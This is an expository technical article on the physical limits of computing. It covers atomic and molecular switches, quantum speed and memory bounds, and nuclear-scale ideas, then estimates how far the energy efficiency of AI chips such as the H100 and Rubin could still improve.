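Memristors come closer to combining small size with speed. A memristor is a two-electrode device whose resistance changes when a voltage builds or breaks a conducting filament, as in the Science Tokyo switch. *2D Memory Transistors for Neuromorphic Computing* cites devices as small as 2 nm across and less than 2 nm thick, switching speeds above 10 GHz, and efficiencies above 10¹⁵ synaptic operations per joule. A synaptic operation is roughly one multiplication and addition in an artificial neural network. These are the best results across all memristors, and may not come from a single device.

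### Why the small part needs so much around it

Wire spacing sets the size of most of these devices. The nanostack's densest wires repeat every 16 nm. A grid of crossing wires at that spacing has one crossing per 256 nm², whether the switch there is one molecule or a patch of them. The nanostack's transistors take up about 1,500 nm² each, so an array of perfect single-molecule switches on this grid would be only about six times denser, even though a molecule covers about 1 nm². Circuits that pass signals directly between neighbours, as IBM's molecules and the dangling bonds do, avoid this limit inside the circuit but still need wires at the edges for inputs and outputs.

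Some atomic and molecular switches work without extreme cold. The diarylethene junctions and Guiyi worked at room temperature, while the phosphorus transistor, the dangling-bond gate and IBM's cascades worked at a few kelvin. A computer at 4 K needs at least 74 joules of refrigeration for each joule of heat it releases. The cold devices all hold their bits weakly. Strong chemical bonds or a thick insulating barrier can keep a bit in place at higher temperatures, though they also make the bit harder to change.

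Building devices atom by atom is slow. *Химики впервые научились удалять отдельные атомы из молекул* (Газета.Ru, January 2026) reported that chemists had used a probe microscope to remove a chosen oxygen atom from the core of a single organic molecule. The experiment had to be done at about −268 °C in an ultra-high vacuum. In most attempts the oxygen moved to the edge of the molecule, and it disappeared completely in only some.

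A microscope that placed one atom per second without mistakes would take about 2,500 years to place one atom for each of the H100's 80 billion transistors. A million tips working in parallel would still need 22 hours per chip to place those atoms. Lithography prints a whole layer of many chips in minutes or less. The MIT and Science Tokyo methods matter mainly because they use chemistry or voltage to place many molecules at once.

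### Has any of them computed faster or more cheaply than silicon?

No complete atomic or molecular computer has been shown to outperform a silicon chip. Most of the devices have never driven a second switch, so they haven't computed anything. The exceptions are IBM's cascades, which ran once, the dangling-bond gate, which needed a microscope for its input and output, and the Penn State and Fudan processors, which are much slower than silicon. MIT's array did a real calculation, but it hasn't been reported to be faster or more energy-efficient than a chip. Ciupa still describes the first working molecular computer as a goal.

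Memristors come closest to beating CMOS. At 10¹⁵ operations per joule, each memristor operation takes one femtojoule. Ho and colleagues estimate about 150 femtojoules for the logic of an FP16 operation, but FP16 is much more precise. A 4-bit multiplication in CMOS takes at least about 30 switchings, or 3 femtojoules at 10⁻¹⁶ joules each. The memristor's advantage is then about threefold, before counting the circuits that convert its analogue currents into digital numbers. These converters and the wires often use more energy than the memory devices.

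The table compares the devices on the tests that a chip imposes. A dash marks a test for which there is no comparable figure.

| Device | Size of active part | Temperature | Speed | On/off ratio | Drove another switch | Endurance | Number made |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 transistor, for comparison | about 10,000 nm² with surroundings | room temperature and above | 1.83 GHz clock | at least thousands | yes | about 6 × 10¹⁵ switchings a year | 80 billion per chip |
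| IBM molecule cascades (2002) | 204 nm² for a three-bit sorter | a few kelvin | — | — | yes | one run, then manual reset | a few circuits |
| Phosphorus-atom transistor (2012) | one atom, electrodes 20 nm apart | 4 K and below | — | — | no | — | single device |
| Dangling-bond OR gate (2018) | under 30 nm² | a few kelvin | — | — | yes, between neighbours | — | a few circuits |
| Diarylethene light switch (2016) | one molecule | room temperature | — | about 100 | no | over 100 cycles by light | 46 |
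| Porphyrin transistor (2024) | one molecule | — | over 7 kHz | over 10,000 | no | over 100,000 cycles | single devices |
| Nickel-compound transistor | about 1 nm | — | — | about 700 | no | — | single devices |
| Weizmann rotor | one molecule | cooled vacuum chamber | — | up to 100 | no | — | single molecules |
| Science Tokyo silver switch with acetylene (2025) | one or a few molecules | — (in vacuum) | — | about 10 to 1,000 | no | molecular state lasts 0.3 seconds | single junctions |
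| MIT molecular layers (2026) | under 1 nm thick, wider electrodes | — | — | — | no, but worked together in an array | up to 100,000 cycles | over 1,000 |
| Guiyi memory (2026) | gate about 20 nm | 27 °C | — | — (0.5-volt shift per electron) | no | — (held its state for 5,000 seconds) | single devices |
| Penn State two-dimensional computer (2025) | channel one molecule thick | room temperature | up to 25 kHz | — | yes | — | over 1,000 of each type |

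## Could anything smaller than an atom compute?

The smallest switches built so far are single atoms and molecules. A smaller switch would have to use the particles inside the atom. Some limits would apply to it whatever it was made of, because every computer has to change from one distinguishable state to another, and quantum mechanics limits how fast that change can happen with a given amount of energy.

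### How energy limits speed

A measurement can tell two quantum states apart with certainty only if they are orthogonal, meaning that a system in one state has no chance of being found in the other. In *The maximum speed of dynamical evolution*, Margolus and Levitin (1998) calculated the minimum time a system needs to reach a state orthogonal to its starting state.

A system with one exact energy never changes in a way that a measurement could detect. A system that does change combines several energies, and each part of the combination oscillates at a rate proportional to its energy. Let p_n be the probability of finding the system with energy E_n, counting upwards from the lowest energy it can have. After a time t, the part with energy E_n has turned through an angle x_n = E_n t/ħ. The new state is orthogonal to the old one when two sums are both zero:

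Σ p_n cos x_n = 0 and Σ p_n sin x_n = 0

Margolus and Levitin then used an inequality that holds for every x from zero upwards:

cos x ≥ 1 − (2/π)(x + sin x)

Multiplying this by p_n and adding over all the energies makes the sine and cosine terms vanish. If E is the average energy, what remains is 0 ≥ 1 − (2/π)(Et/ħ), and therefore

t ≥ πħ/2E

Under the Margolus–Levitin bound, a system with energy E can change state at most 2E/(πħ) times per second, or about 6 × 10³³ times for each joule it contains.

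A system that combines energies of zero and 2E in equal parts reaches the bound exactly, but it only alternates between two states. A system that passes through a long sequence of different states can go at most half as fast, so Margolus and Levitin give a limit of 3 × 10³³ operations per second per joule.

An older bound, due to Mandelstam and Tamm, uses the spread of a system's energy instead of its average. It allowed a system with little energy but a very wide spread to change arbitrarily fast, which Margolus and Levitin ruled out. According to Levitin and Toffoli (2009), in *The fundamental limit on the rate of quantum dynamics*, the two bounds coincide when the spread equals the average, and certain states then reach both. *Systems that saturate the Margolus-Levitin quantum speed limit* (2025) finds that a system with some chance of being in every one of its possible states always falls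 short of the Margolus-Levitin bound. This includes anything in thermal equilibrium above absolute zero.

For a switch with energy kT ln 2 at room temperature, the bound gives a minimum switching time of 0.058 picoseconds, close to the 0.04 picoseconds that Zhirnov and colleagues got from a rougher version of the same relation. At the 10⁻¹⁶ joules of an efficient logic gate, the bound would allow a change of state every 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁸ seconds, about one 330-millionth of an H100 clock cycle.

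Spreading the energy over more switches leaves the total number of operations per second the same, because each switch then has less energy and runs more slowly.

### Bremermann's limit and the Bekenstein bound

Because E = mc², a limit on computing speed per joule implies a limit per kilogram. In 1962, before the Margolus–Levitin bound existed, Hans-Joachim Bremermann published a limit of c²/h, or 1.36 × 10⁵⁰ bits per second per kilogram, where c is the speed of light and h is Planck's constant. Critics objected that he had misread the relation between energy and time, but the Margolus–Levitin bound is only four times higher.

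Cryptographers use Bremermann's limit to choose the length of secret keys. A computer with the mass of the Earth, running at this limit, could try every 256-bit key in about two and a half minutes, but it would need more than 10⁷¹ years to try every 512-bit key.

The Bekenstein bound, which Jacob Bekenstein derived in 1981, limits memory. It caps the information that a sphere of radius R and total energy E can hold at

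I ≤ 2πRE/(ħc ln 2) bits

One kilogram of matter in a one-litre sphere could hold at most 1.6 × 10⁴² bits. Matter at ordinary densities holds far less, and only a black hole reaches the bound.

### Lloyd's ultimate laptop

In *Ultimate physical limits to computation*, Lloyd (2000) asked what a one-kilogram, one-litre computer could do if it ran at the limits of physics. He called this computer the "ultimate laptop".

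If all the mass of a one-kilogram computer were available as energy, it would have 9 × 10¹⁶ joules. Multiplying this by 2/πħ gives a maximum of 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations per second.

The computer's memory depends on how many states its energy can produce within a litre. Lloyd estimated this by treating the computer as a box of radiation, because a given amount of energy can take the most states when it is spread out as light and other very light particles. The radiation would have a temperature of 5.87 × 10⁸ K, nearly 40 times that of the Sun's core, and an entropy equivalent to 2.1 × 10³¹ bits. Each bit could change about 10¹⁹ times per second. That is about 10¹⁰ changes in the time light takes to cross the machine, so it would have to work almost entirely in parallel.

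Reaching these figures would require converting every atom into energy and precisely controlling the result. Lloyd says the memory would resemble a thermonuclear explosion or a small piece of the Big Bang. A hydrogen bomb releases part of the energy in matter, but nobody can control the explosion so that it carries out a sequence of logical steps. Lloyd assumes such control is possible in principle but acknowledges that nothing like it exists today.

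Lloyd also considers errors. The machine's logic could be reversible, but correcting a mistake means sending the bits that describe it out through the surface. At 10⁵⁰ operations per second, the machine could tolerate fewer than one error in 10 billion operations. Even then, it would need 4 × 10²⁶ watts flowing in and out, roughly the total output of the Sun. Energy equivalent to the machine's own mass would pass through it in less than a nanosecond. He concludes that a real machine would have to run more slowly than the limit allows.

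Today's computers fall far short of the physical limits partly because nearly all their energy stays in the mass of their atoms, and partly because they use billions of particles to hold one bit. Lloyd points out that this redundancy makes bits stable and easy to control. He expects the memory limit to be easier to approach than the speed limit.

### A kilogram of ordinary matter

A computer has to remain solid, so a more realistic calculation uses only energies that leave atoms intact. Reilly and Lloyd's *Physical complexity and black hole quantum computers* (2025) puts the free energy of a strong chemical bond at about 1 eV. A kilogram of carbon contains 5 × 10²⁵ atoms, so 1 eV per atom is 8 million joules, about twice what a kilogram of TNT releases. At 6 × 10³³ operations per second per joule, the limit is about 5 × 10⁴⁰ operations per second.

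Lloyd's own estimate for ordinary matter is 10⁴⁰ operations per second. He assumed that about 10²⁵ atomic nuclei each store one bit, and that the electrical forces between nuclei and electrons allow 10¹⁵ operations per second on each bit.

| Energy available for computing in one kilogram | Joules | Most operations per second |
|---|---|---|
| All of the mass | 9 × 10¹⁶ | 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ |
| The energy that binds nuclei together, about 8 MeV per proton or neutron | 8 × 10¹⁴ | 5 × 10⁴⁸ |
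| Chemical bonds in carbon, 1 eV per atom | 8 × 10⁶ | 5 × 10⁴⁰ |

An MeV is a million electronvolts. The carbon figure would be about seven times higher if it included all the energy that holds a diamond's atoms together, but using all of it would mean taking the diamond apart.

Estimates of when computers might reach such limits vary with the starting point. Lloyd calculated that a laptop of 2000 was forty orders of magnitude short of his ultimate laptop. Closing that gap would take 250 years at the pace of Moore's law, which he thought highly unlikely to continue that long. Physics Today's *The ultimate speed limit for computers* (2009) reports a shorter estimate of 75 to 80 years from Levitin, who found a gap of about 10¹⁶ between processors and the quantum limit for the same energy. That is 53 doublings, or 80 years if each takes 18 months. In the same article, the computer scientist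 Scott Aaronson called the estimate extremely optimistic because he expected Moore's law to last no more than another 20 years.

### A limit on speed, not on heat

The energy in the Margolus–Levitin bound is the energy a computer contains while it runs. The computer need not turn that energy into heat, and a perfectly reversible machine could keep reusing the same joule. The figure of 6 × 10³³ is therefore in operations per second for each joule present, not operations per joule consumed.

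Heat would limit a real kilogram of carbon long before the speed limit did. If each of its 5 × 10⁴⁰ operations per second erased one bit at room temperature, the Landauer limit would make it give off 1.4 × 10²⁰ watts. Removing that heat at 1,000 watts per cm² would take a surface about the size of Antarctica. A one-kilogram cube of diamond has a surface of 260 cm², which could shed 260 kilowatts at that rate. That allows 9 × 10²⁵ bit erasures per second, about 500 trillion times fewer than the speed limit does.

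Reversible logic would remove the heat from deliberate erasure but not the heat from correcting errors. Reilly and Lloyd calculate that each operation with error rate ε adds entropy of about ε log(1/ε), so the energy needed grows in proportion to the length of the computation, however small ε is. If the carbon computer ran at its speed limit and made one error in 10¹⁵ operations, error correction alone would release at least 7 megawatts of heat, more than 25 times what the cube could shed.

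### Does every operation need a new state?

The Margolus–Levitin bound limits how fast a system can change from one distinguishable state to another. Treating it as a limit on computing assumes that each logical step needs such a change. This is true of ordinary computers, but two papers from 2017 describe quantum computations whose steps don't all need one.

Jordan (2017), in *Fast quantum computation at arbitrarily low energy*, designed a quantum computer with a built-in clock that counts its steps. The clock starts as a wave spread over as many steps as the whole computation has, rather than at one definite step as in an ordinary machine. These starting steps are blank, so no work has happened yet. The wave then moves along the line of steps like a particle, passes through the steps that contain the logic gates, and ends among more blank steps. Measuring the machine then gives the finished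 answer with at least 88% probability in his worked example.

The wave is so wide that it overlaps heavily with its earlier position as it moves, so the machine passes through only about three fully distinguishable states in the whole computation. The computation takes roughly the minimum time needed to flip a single bit with the same energy. It is very uncertain when each gate acts, but the uncertainties are correlated, so the gates still act in the right order.

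Jordan concludes that energy alone can't limit computing speed, and that a limit also requires a cap on how densely matter can hold information and how fast signals can travel. The review *Quantum speed limits* (2017) makes the same point. In Jordan's simplest version, the clock needs a separate quantum bit for every step, so a longer computation needs a bigger machine.

*Computing with a single qubit faster than the computation quantum speed limit* (Sinitsyn, 2017) gives a much smaller example. A qubit is a quantum system with two distinguishable states and a continuous range of combinations between them. Sinitsyn turns a qubit by a small angle, π/n, for each 1 in a long string of 0s and 1s. An ordinary computer would have to flip bits fully to count the 1s. Each small turn needs only 1/n of the energy for a full flip in the same time, so at a fixed energy the qubit can work n times faster.

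However, the final measurement only gives a number, either 0 or n, that is certainly not the remainder when the count of 1s is divided by 2n. Most problems require more than ruling out one value, and small errors in the turns build up over a long string. Both papers weaken the bound as a theorem about all computation, but neither shows how to speed up conventional logic, where every intermediate bit must be readable.

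### The energy needed to confine an electron

Smaller switches could in principle be faster. Lloyd calculates that two charged particles can carry out a quantum logic operation in about 215 times the time light takes to travel between them. At the 0.3 nm between neighbouring atoms in a solid, the operation takes about 2 × 10⁻¹⁶ seconds. At one femtometre (fm), a millionth of a nanometre and roughly the radius of a proton, it would take 7 × 10⁻²² seconds.

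The obstacle to computing at scales smaller than an atom is the energy needed to hold particles that close together. Under the uncertainty relation, a particle confined to a region of size x has a momentum of at least about ħ/x. For an electron in a region the size of an atom, this gives an energy of a few electronvolts, which is why chemical reactions involve energies of that order. In a much smaller region, the electron moves at nearly the speed of light and its energy is about ħc/x, or 197 MeV divided by x in femtometres.

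| Size of region | Energy of a confined electron | Energy of a confined proton |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 nm (an atom) | 3.8 eV | 0.002 eV |
| 0.001 nm | 37,000 eV | 21 eV |
| 7 fm (radius of a uranium nucleus) | 28 MeV | 0.4 MeV |
| 1 fm (radius of a proton) | 200 MeV | 20 MeV |

No known force would hold an electron in such a region. The electrical attraction of a proton at 1 fm amounts to 1.4 MeV, far below the 200 MeV required. For a uranium nucleus at 7 fm, it is about 19 MeV, still below the 28 MeV required at that distance. An energy of 200 MeV is also enough to create nearly 200 pairs of electrons and positrons (the electron's antiparticle), so the region wouldn't reliably contain just one electron for long.

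Heavier particles take less energy to confine to a small space, and physicists have made smaller atoms by replacing an electron with a muon, which is 207 times as heavy. Replacing the electron in hydrogen makes the atom nearly 200 times smaller. But making a muon takes at least 106 MeV, and muons decay after about 2.2 microseconds on average, or about 4,000 cycles of the H100's clock.

Protons and neutrons are heavy enough for the strong nuclear force to hold them in a space smaller than an atom. A bit stored in a space that small would therefore have to be a state of the nucleus.

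### Bits stored in nuclear spins

Bits of this kind already exist. Many nuclei have a spin, which makes them behave like tiny magnets that can point along a magnetic field or against it. In 2000, Lloyd described existing quantum computers that stored one bit per nuclear spin and ran a few hundred operations on fewer than ten qubits. A year later, a team led by Isaac Chuang at IBM factored the number 15 with seven nuclear spins in a specially designed molecule.

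Lloyd points out that these machines reach the Margolus–Levitin bound if the only energy counted is that of the spin's interaction with the magnetic field that flips it. But this energy is tiny, so the flips are slow. A proton's magnetism is about 660 times weaker than an electron's, and flipping its spin with a field of one thousandth of a tesla takes at least 12 microseconds, or about 21,000 cycles of the H100's clock. An operation between two neighbouring nuclei in a molecule usually takes milliseconds because the nuclei affect each other even more weakly than the field affects them.

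Weak coupling also makes nuclear spins good at storing information. In a field of one tesla, the two directions of a proton's spin differ in energy by about 1/150,000 of kT. Heat would immediately erase a bit protected only by an energy barrier that small, but the spin survives because hardly anything around it can turn it. Sinitsyn cites trapped calcium-43 ions, whose qubits depend on the nuclear spin and last for 50 seconds. The same isolation makes the bit slow to write and read.

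Nuclei used as spin bits can't be packed more closely than atoms. A nucleus is about 20,000 times narrower than its atom, but the electrons around it keep the next nucleus a few tenths of a nanometre away. The electrons also carry most of the interaction between nuclei in a molecule. A nucleus with a larger spin has more than two possible directions. Antimony-123 has eight, enough to store three bits per atom. Chuang's experiment used about 10¹⁸ copies of its molecule to get a readable signal.

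### Switching a nucleus between energy levels

A nucleus can also store a bit by holding extra energy. Its protons and neutrons have energy levels, as an atom's electrons do, but the gaps between them usually range from thousands to millions of electronvolts. With 1 MeV, the Margolus–Levitin bound would allow a change every 10⁻²¹ seconds, a million times faster than with the 1 eV of a chemical bond.

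A nuclear computer would use much more energy than silicon. A switch that lost 1 MeV per operation would release 1.6 × 10⁻¹³ joules, about 1,600 times as much as an efficient CMOS gate. The computer would have to recover almost all of its energy after every operation using gamma rays, and nobody has good mirrors or circuits for them.

Some excited nuclei last long enough to serve as memory. One state of hafnium-178, with an extra 2.4 MeV of energy, has a half-life of 31 years. Changing such a state on command is difficult. In 1999 a group led by Carl Collins in Texas claimed to have released hafnium's energy early with X-rays, but an experiment at Argonne National Laboratory with far more intense X-rays found no effect.

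Thorium-229 is the exception, because its first excited state is only 8.4 eV above its lowest one, within reach of an ultraviolet laser with a wavelength of 148 nm. In 2024, a German and Austrian team first excited the nucleus with a laser, in thorium atoms embedded in a crystal, and groups in the United States soon did so more precisely. The main goal is a clock that keeps time by the nucleus, which makes it less sensitive to its surroundings than an atomic clock.

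The thorium experiments show that a laser can change the state of a nucleus, which is one of the things a switch needs. But the excited state in the crystal lasts about ten minutes because the nucleus responds so weakly to light. The wavelength is about 10 million times the width of the nucleus, so the laser excites many nuclei at once. In a logic gate, one nucleus would have to control another, and the 2024 experiments didn't attempt this. A thorium bit would also take up a whole atom.

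### Femtotechnology

Making a machine smaller than atoms would mean removing the electrons that keep nuclei apart. The AI researchers Hugo de Garis and Ben Goertzel have proposed engineering at the scale of the nucleus, which they call femtotechnology. Protons and neutrons are made of quarks and gluons, and de Garis suggested looking for processes among these particles that could act as the parts of a computer. In a 2011 essay, Goertzel discussed whether matter as dense as that in collapsed stars could be stable outside a star. Others have imagined complex "molecules" of protons and neutrons on the surface of a neutron star.

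No experiment supports a logic device smaller than an atom. Femtotechnology proposals are speculative, with no worked-out design for a gate and no known way to make the material they would need. Gravity holds a neutron star's matter together, but without that pressure a lump of neutrons would fly apart, and a free neutron decays in about 15 minutes. Protons repel one another, so nuclei become unstable as they get larger. Some physicists have suggested that matter containing strange quarks could be stable in bulk, but searches haven't found any.

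Even a stable material as dense as a nucleus would be limited by how fast heat could be removed. A kilogram of it would form a cube 1.6 micrometres wide. If coolant could still remove 1,000 watts per cm², the cube could shed about 0.00016 watts, enough for 6 × 10¹⁶ bit erasures per second. The same mass of diamond could support more than a billion times as many because it has a larger surface.

Particle colliders already put matter into this state for an instant. Lloyd considers a collision between two nuclei of 100 particles each at the Brookhaven collider in the United States. The collision lasts 10⁻²⁵ seconds, which is enough time for about 10⁴ operations on 10⁴ bits, or one operation per bit. He suggests that researchers could set the input by preparing the nuclei, but he expects them to learn about nuclear collisions and sees no prospect of useful general computing.

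A black hole is the most extreme form of collapsed matter. One with a mass of one kilogram would have a radius of 1.5 × 10⁻²⁷ metres, more than 500 billion times smaller than a proton. Lloyd calculates that it would have the same maximum speed as his laptop but only 4 × 10¹⁶ bits of memory. It would evaporate in about 10⁻¹⁹ seconds, performing at most about 10³² operations and releasing as much energy as a 20-megaton bomb.

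The answer would have to come out in the radiation from the evaporating hole, and physicists have no complete theory of how that happens. Reilly and Lloyd revisited the idea in 2025 and found that errors alone probably make computing with a black hole impossible. The hole performs so many operations, and has so little room to store a record of its errors, that a one-kilogram hole could tolerate only about one error in 2 × 10¹⁵ operations. They add that black holes seem to scramble information so thoroughly that it is hard to imagine how anyone could program one or decode its output.

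## How much more computing per joule could AI hardware deliver?

The newest AI chips do about 10¹³ low-precision operations per joule. Two estimates of how far this could rise differ by more than four orders of magnitude once both use the same precision. Ho and colleagues, in work for the research institute Epoch AI, expect conventional chips to stop improving at roughly 200 times the efficiency of the H100. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025), which its publisher labels a rough research note, estimates that efficiency could improve by about six orders of magnitude if chips approach the Landauer limit. The estimates are for different kinds of machine, and neither gives much weight to the energy chips use to move data.

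### The efficiency of present AI chips

The usual measure of computing per joule is a chip's peak arithmetic rate divided by its rated power. The H100 does about 10¹⁵ FP16 operations per second at 700 watts, or 1.4 × 10¹² operations per joule. Each operation therefore takes about 700 femtojoules. The logic for one operation needs only about 150 femtojoules, so nearly four-fifths of the energy is used outside that logic.

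Wccftech's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin achieves 40 million times more compute in 10 years* lists Rubin's peak training rates as 4,000 trillion operations per second at FP16, 17,500 trillion at FP8 and 35,000 trillion at NVFP4, Nvidia's own 4-bit format. The 4-bit rate for running a trained model is higher, at 50,000 trillion, but it probably relies on hardware that compresses data, so the training rate is the safer measure. AgentWiki's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin*, a weaker source, describes the chip's power ratings of 1.8 and 2.3 kilowatts as alternative settings. It is unclear which one the peak rates require, so the table gives a range.

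NVIDIA also quotes totals for a 100-megawatt data centre with 40,000 Rubin chips. That is 2.5 kilowatts per chip, which presumably includes the other processors, the network and the cooling.

| Precision | H100, FLOP per joule | Rubin chip | Rubin data centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| FP16 | 1.4 × 10¹² | 1.7 to 2.2 × 10¹² | 1.6 × 10¹² |
| FP8 | 2.9 × 10¹² | 7.6 to 9.7 × 10¹² | 7.0 × 10¹² |
| 4-bit (NVFP4, training) | — | 1.5 to 1.9 × 10¹³ | 1.4 × 10¹³ |

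Rubin came four years after the H100 was announced. At FP16, it is at most 1.6 times as efficient as the H100. At FP8, it is 2.7 to 3.4 times as efficient, in line with the 2.8 times expected from a doubling every 2.7 years. Much of the recent gain has therefore come from circuits built for low precision, and gains from lower precision will run out because numbers can't get much shorter than 4 bits.

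### A ceiling for conventional chips

Ho and colleagues add two energies for each 4-bit operation, one for switching transistors and one for charging the wires between them:

E = Q × N + C × L × N × V²

Q is the energy lost per switching and N is the number of switchings per operation. Each switching also charges one wire, of length L and capacitance C per unit length, to the supply voltage V. The usual factor of ½ is missing because charging and draining the wire each dissipate ½CLV².

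| Quantity | Range | Middle of the range (geometric) |
|---|---|---|
| Energy per switching, Q | 3 × 10⁻²⁰ to 10⁻¹⁸ J | 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁹ J |
| Switchings per FP4 operation, N | 30 to 3,000 | 300 |
| Wire capacitance, C | 0.02 to 0.2 femtofarads per micrometre | 0.063 |
| Wire length per switching, L | 12.5 to 190 nm | 49 nm |
| Supply voltage, V | 0.1 to 0.6 volts | 0.24 volts |

The range for N starts from the 4-bit multiplier, which has about 300 transistors, a tenth of which switch at each step. The top of the range allows for ten times as much circuitry and little energy saved by idle transistors.

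Ho and colleagues estimated the length of wire per transistor from the H100's power use. If all of its 700 watts went into charging wires at about one volt, and a tenth of its transistors switched in each cycle, each transistor would have about 240 nm of wire. That is five times the 48 nm between neighbouring gates in a "3 nm" process. They assumed the same ratio of wire length to gate spacing for future chips, with gates 2.5 to 38 nm apart.

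At the middle values, switching takes 5.2 × 10⁻¹⁷ joules per operation and the wires take 5.5 × 10⁻¹⁷, so one joule would power about 9 × 10¹⁵ operations. Ho and colleagues drew random values from all the ranges many times, with each order of magnitude equally likely, and allowed the quantities to be correlated. The geometric mean was 4.7 × 10¹⁵ FP4 operations per joule. This is lower than the middle-value figure because a large value for either term makes the total energy large, however small the other term is. The standard deviation was 0.7 orders of magnitude, so the range within one standard deviation of the mean is about 9 × 10¹⁴ to 2.4 × 10¹⁶.

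A simple multiplier's circuitry grows with the square of the number of bits, so an FP16 operation should take 16 times as much energy as an FP4 one. That puts the FP16 ceiling at 2.9 × 10¹⁴ operations per joule, 207 times the H100's efficiency. Ho and colleagues put the likely room for improvement at 50 to 1,000 times.

The paper contains two numerical errors. It gives kT ln 2 at 300 K as 4 × 10⁻²¹ joules, which is the value of kT. The correct figure is 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. This barely affects the result, because the range for Q comes from earlier studies of switching energy. A summary table also lists the best case for the wires as 1.3 × 10¹⁸ operations per joule, but multiplying the ranges gives 1.3 × 10¹⁹. The simulation probably used the right values, since its result is consistent with the ranges.

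### Are the model's inputs realistic?

The lowest switching energy in the range, 3 × 10⁻²⁰ joules, is only about 7 kT. Heat would carry an electron over a barrier of that height about once in 1,400 attempts. If the range is instead 63 to 250 kT, which is what a year without thermal errors requires, the middle value of Q triples.

Tunnelling and contact size also make gates 2.5 nm apart implausible. If wire length stayed at 190 nm per switching event, wire energy would be about four times the middle value.

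Together, the two changes raise the energy per operation at the middle values by a factor of about 3.4. If the simulated mean fell by the same factor, the ceiling would be about 60 times the H100's efficiency, within Ho and colleagues' band but near the bottom.

The assumed wire capacitance also looks optimistic. Ho and colleagues found that industry roadmaps published between 2007 and 2022 kept wire capacitance at about 0.2 femtofarads per micrometre, and the 2022 roadmap projected no fall over the next 15 years. Better insulating materials could cut it by at most a factor of about four, but the assumed range extends to a factor of ten.

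Voltage matters most because wire energy depends on its square. The theoretical minimum for a transistor circuit is 36 millivolts. Ho and colleagues rejected that as unworkable because a transistor's on current would then be at most about four times its off current. In studies they cite, a 16-bit multiplier used the least energy at about 0.2 volts. Another study argued that practical chips need 0.5 volts, made up of 0.2 to keep leakage acceptable and 0.3 to drive enough current.

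The model leaves out leakage. Ho and colleagues cite a measured leakage of about 2 × 10⁻¹³ amperes per fin-shaped transistor, a design whose gate wraps around three sides of the channel. Eighty billion of these would leak only 0.01 watts. But lowering the turn-on voltage by 0.3 volts multiplies leakage by about 100,000. The same chip on a 0.3-volt supply would leak several hundred watts, so designers can't have both the lowest voltages and negligible leakage.

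Other technologies could take a chip past the ceiling, which is a forecast for CMOS alone and has a wide margin of error. Ho and colleagues define CMOS as digital logic that stores bits as electric charge, keeps memory separate from logic and discards its signal energy. This excludes analogue and optical devices, computing inside memory, carbon nanotube wires and adiabatic circuits.

### The room left above Rubin

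| Precision | Ceiling, FLOP per joule | Rubin chip | Room left |
|---|---|---|---|
| FP16 | 2.9 × 10¹⁴ | 1.7 to 2.2 × 10¹² | 130 to 170 times |
| FP8 | 1.2 × 10¹⁵ | 7.6 to 9.7 × 10¹² | 120 to 150 times |
| FP4 | 4.7 × 10¹⁵ | 1.5 to 1.9 × 10¹³ | 240 to 310 times |

The room for improvement is greater at FP4 because Rubin doesn't follow the square rule. Its rate only doubles from FP8 to 4-bit arithmetic, but the rule predicts it should quadruple, so the energy used for things other than multiplication makes up a larger share of the total as the numbers get shorter.

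Increasing computing per joule by a factor of 130 to 310 would take seven to eight doublings, or about 20 years at one doubling every 2.7 years. The more cautious inputs reduce the factor to between 35 and 90 and the time to between 14 and 18 years.

The ceiling on efficiency matters little to chip buyers for now, because electricity costs them much less than the chips do. Ho and colleagues estimated in 2023 that an H100 cost about $30,000 and five years of electricity for it about $3,000. If chips keep getting cheaper and efficiency stalls, electricity will eventually set the minimum price of computing.

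### How many bits does one operation erase?

Forethought starts from the Landauer limit of about 3 × 10²⁰ bit erasures per joule. An 8-bit operation takes in two 8-bit numbers and outputs one, so it erases at least 8 bits, or about 10 with intermediate steps. That allows 3 × 10¹⁹ operations per joule, about 6.5 orders of magnitude above a present-day figure of 10¹³, which is close to Rubin's efficiency at FP8.

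The operation as a whole erases at least 8 bits of information if the machine discards both inputs and keeps only the result. An ordinary multiplier erases more, because it also produces dozens of intermediate partial products and carries, and every gate overwrites its previous output at each new calculation.

The AND gate's minimum dissipation of 0.824 kT corresponds to erasing 1.19 bits. *Minimally dissipative multi-bit logical operations* (2025) derives the same minimum, (3/4) kT ln 3, for a NAND gate. Outputs that are usually 0 carry less than one bit, so one bit per gate is a reasonable average. *Energy-Efficient Algorithms* (2016) likewise describes ordinary processors as discarding up to one bit per gate in each clock cycle.

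The number of erasures therefore roughly equals the number of gates. If a full adder takes five gates and a half adder two, Ho and colleagues' 4-bit multiplier has 64 gates. The same layout at 8 bits has 64 AND gates, 48 full adders and 8 half adders, or 320 gates in total.

*Large-Scale Optical Neural Networks based on Photoelectric Multiplication* (2018) lists gate counts for five multiplier designs:

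| Multiplier design | Gates at 8 bits | Gates at 16 bits | Gates at 32 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wallace and Booth | 33 | 221 | 1,077 |
| Vedic | 49 | 281 | 1,321 |
| Ripple-carry | 96 | 384 | 1,536 |
| Braun | 344 | 1,456 | 5,984 |
| Serial-parallel | 384 | 1,536 | 6,144 |

The count for the Braun multiplier, a plain grid of AND gates and adders, is close to the count of 320. The lowest entries are hard to accept as counts of ordinary gates. The Wallace and Booth design, for example, supposedly needs 168 transistors for 8 bits, less than half the 368 that Ho and colleagues count for a 4-bit multiplier. An 8-bit floating-point number uses some of its bits for an exponent, which makes the multiplication smaller but adds gates to align and round the results.

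With 344 gates each using at least kT ln 2, an 8-bit multiplication takes at least 10⁻¹⁸ joules, so one joule allows at most about 10¹⁸ multiplications. That is about a thirtieth of Forethought's figure. To reach Forethought's figure, the multiplier would have to get down to 10 erasures by running its steps backwards to clear the partial products, as in Bennett's method. Forethought presents the figure as a ballpark limit for non-reversible computing, but a machine that reached it would be reversible almost everywhere except at its inputs.

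### Why a multiply-accumulate has no fixed minimum

A machine with reversible circuits doesn't have to discard its inputs. Most of the arithmetic in a neural network consists of multiply-accumulate steps, which multiply an input by a weight (one of the network's stored numbers) and add the product to a running total. If the machine keeps the input and the weight, it can recover the old total by subtracting their product from the new one. The step therefore loses no information, and the Landauer limit sets no minimum energy for it. The weight has to stay in memory anyway, because the network will use it again.

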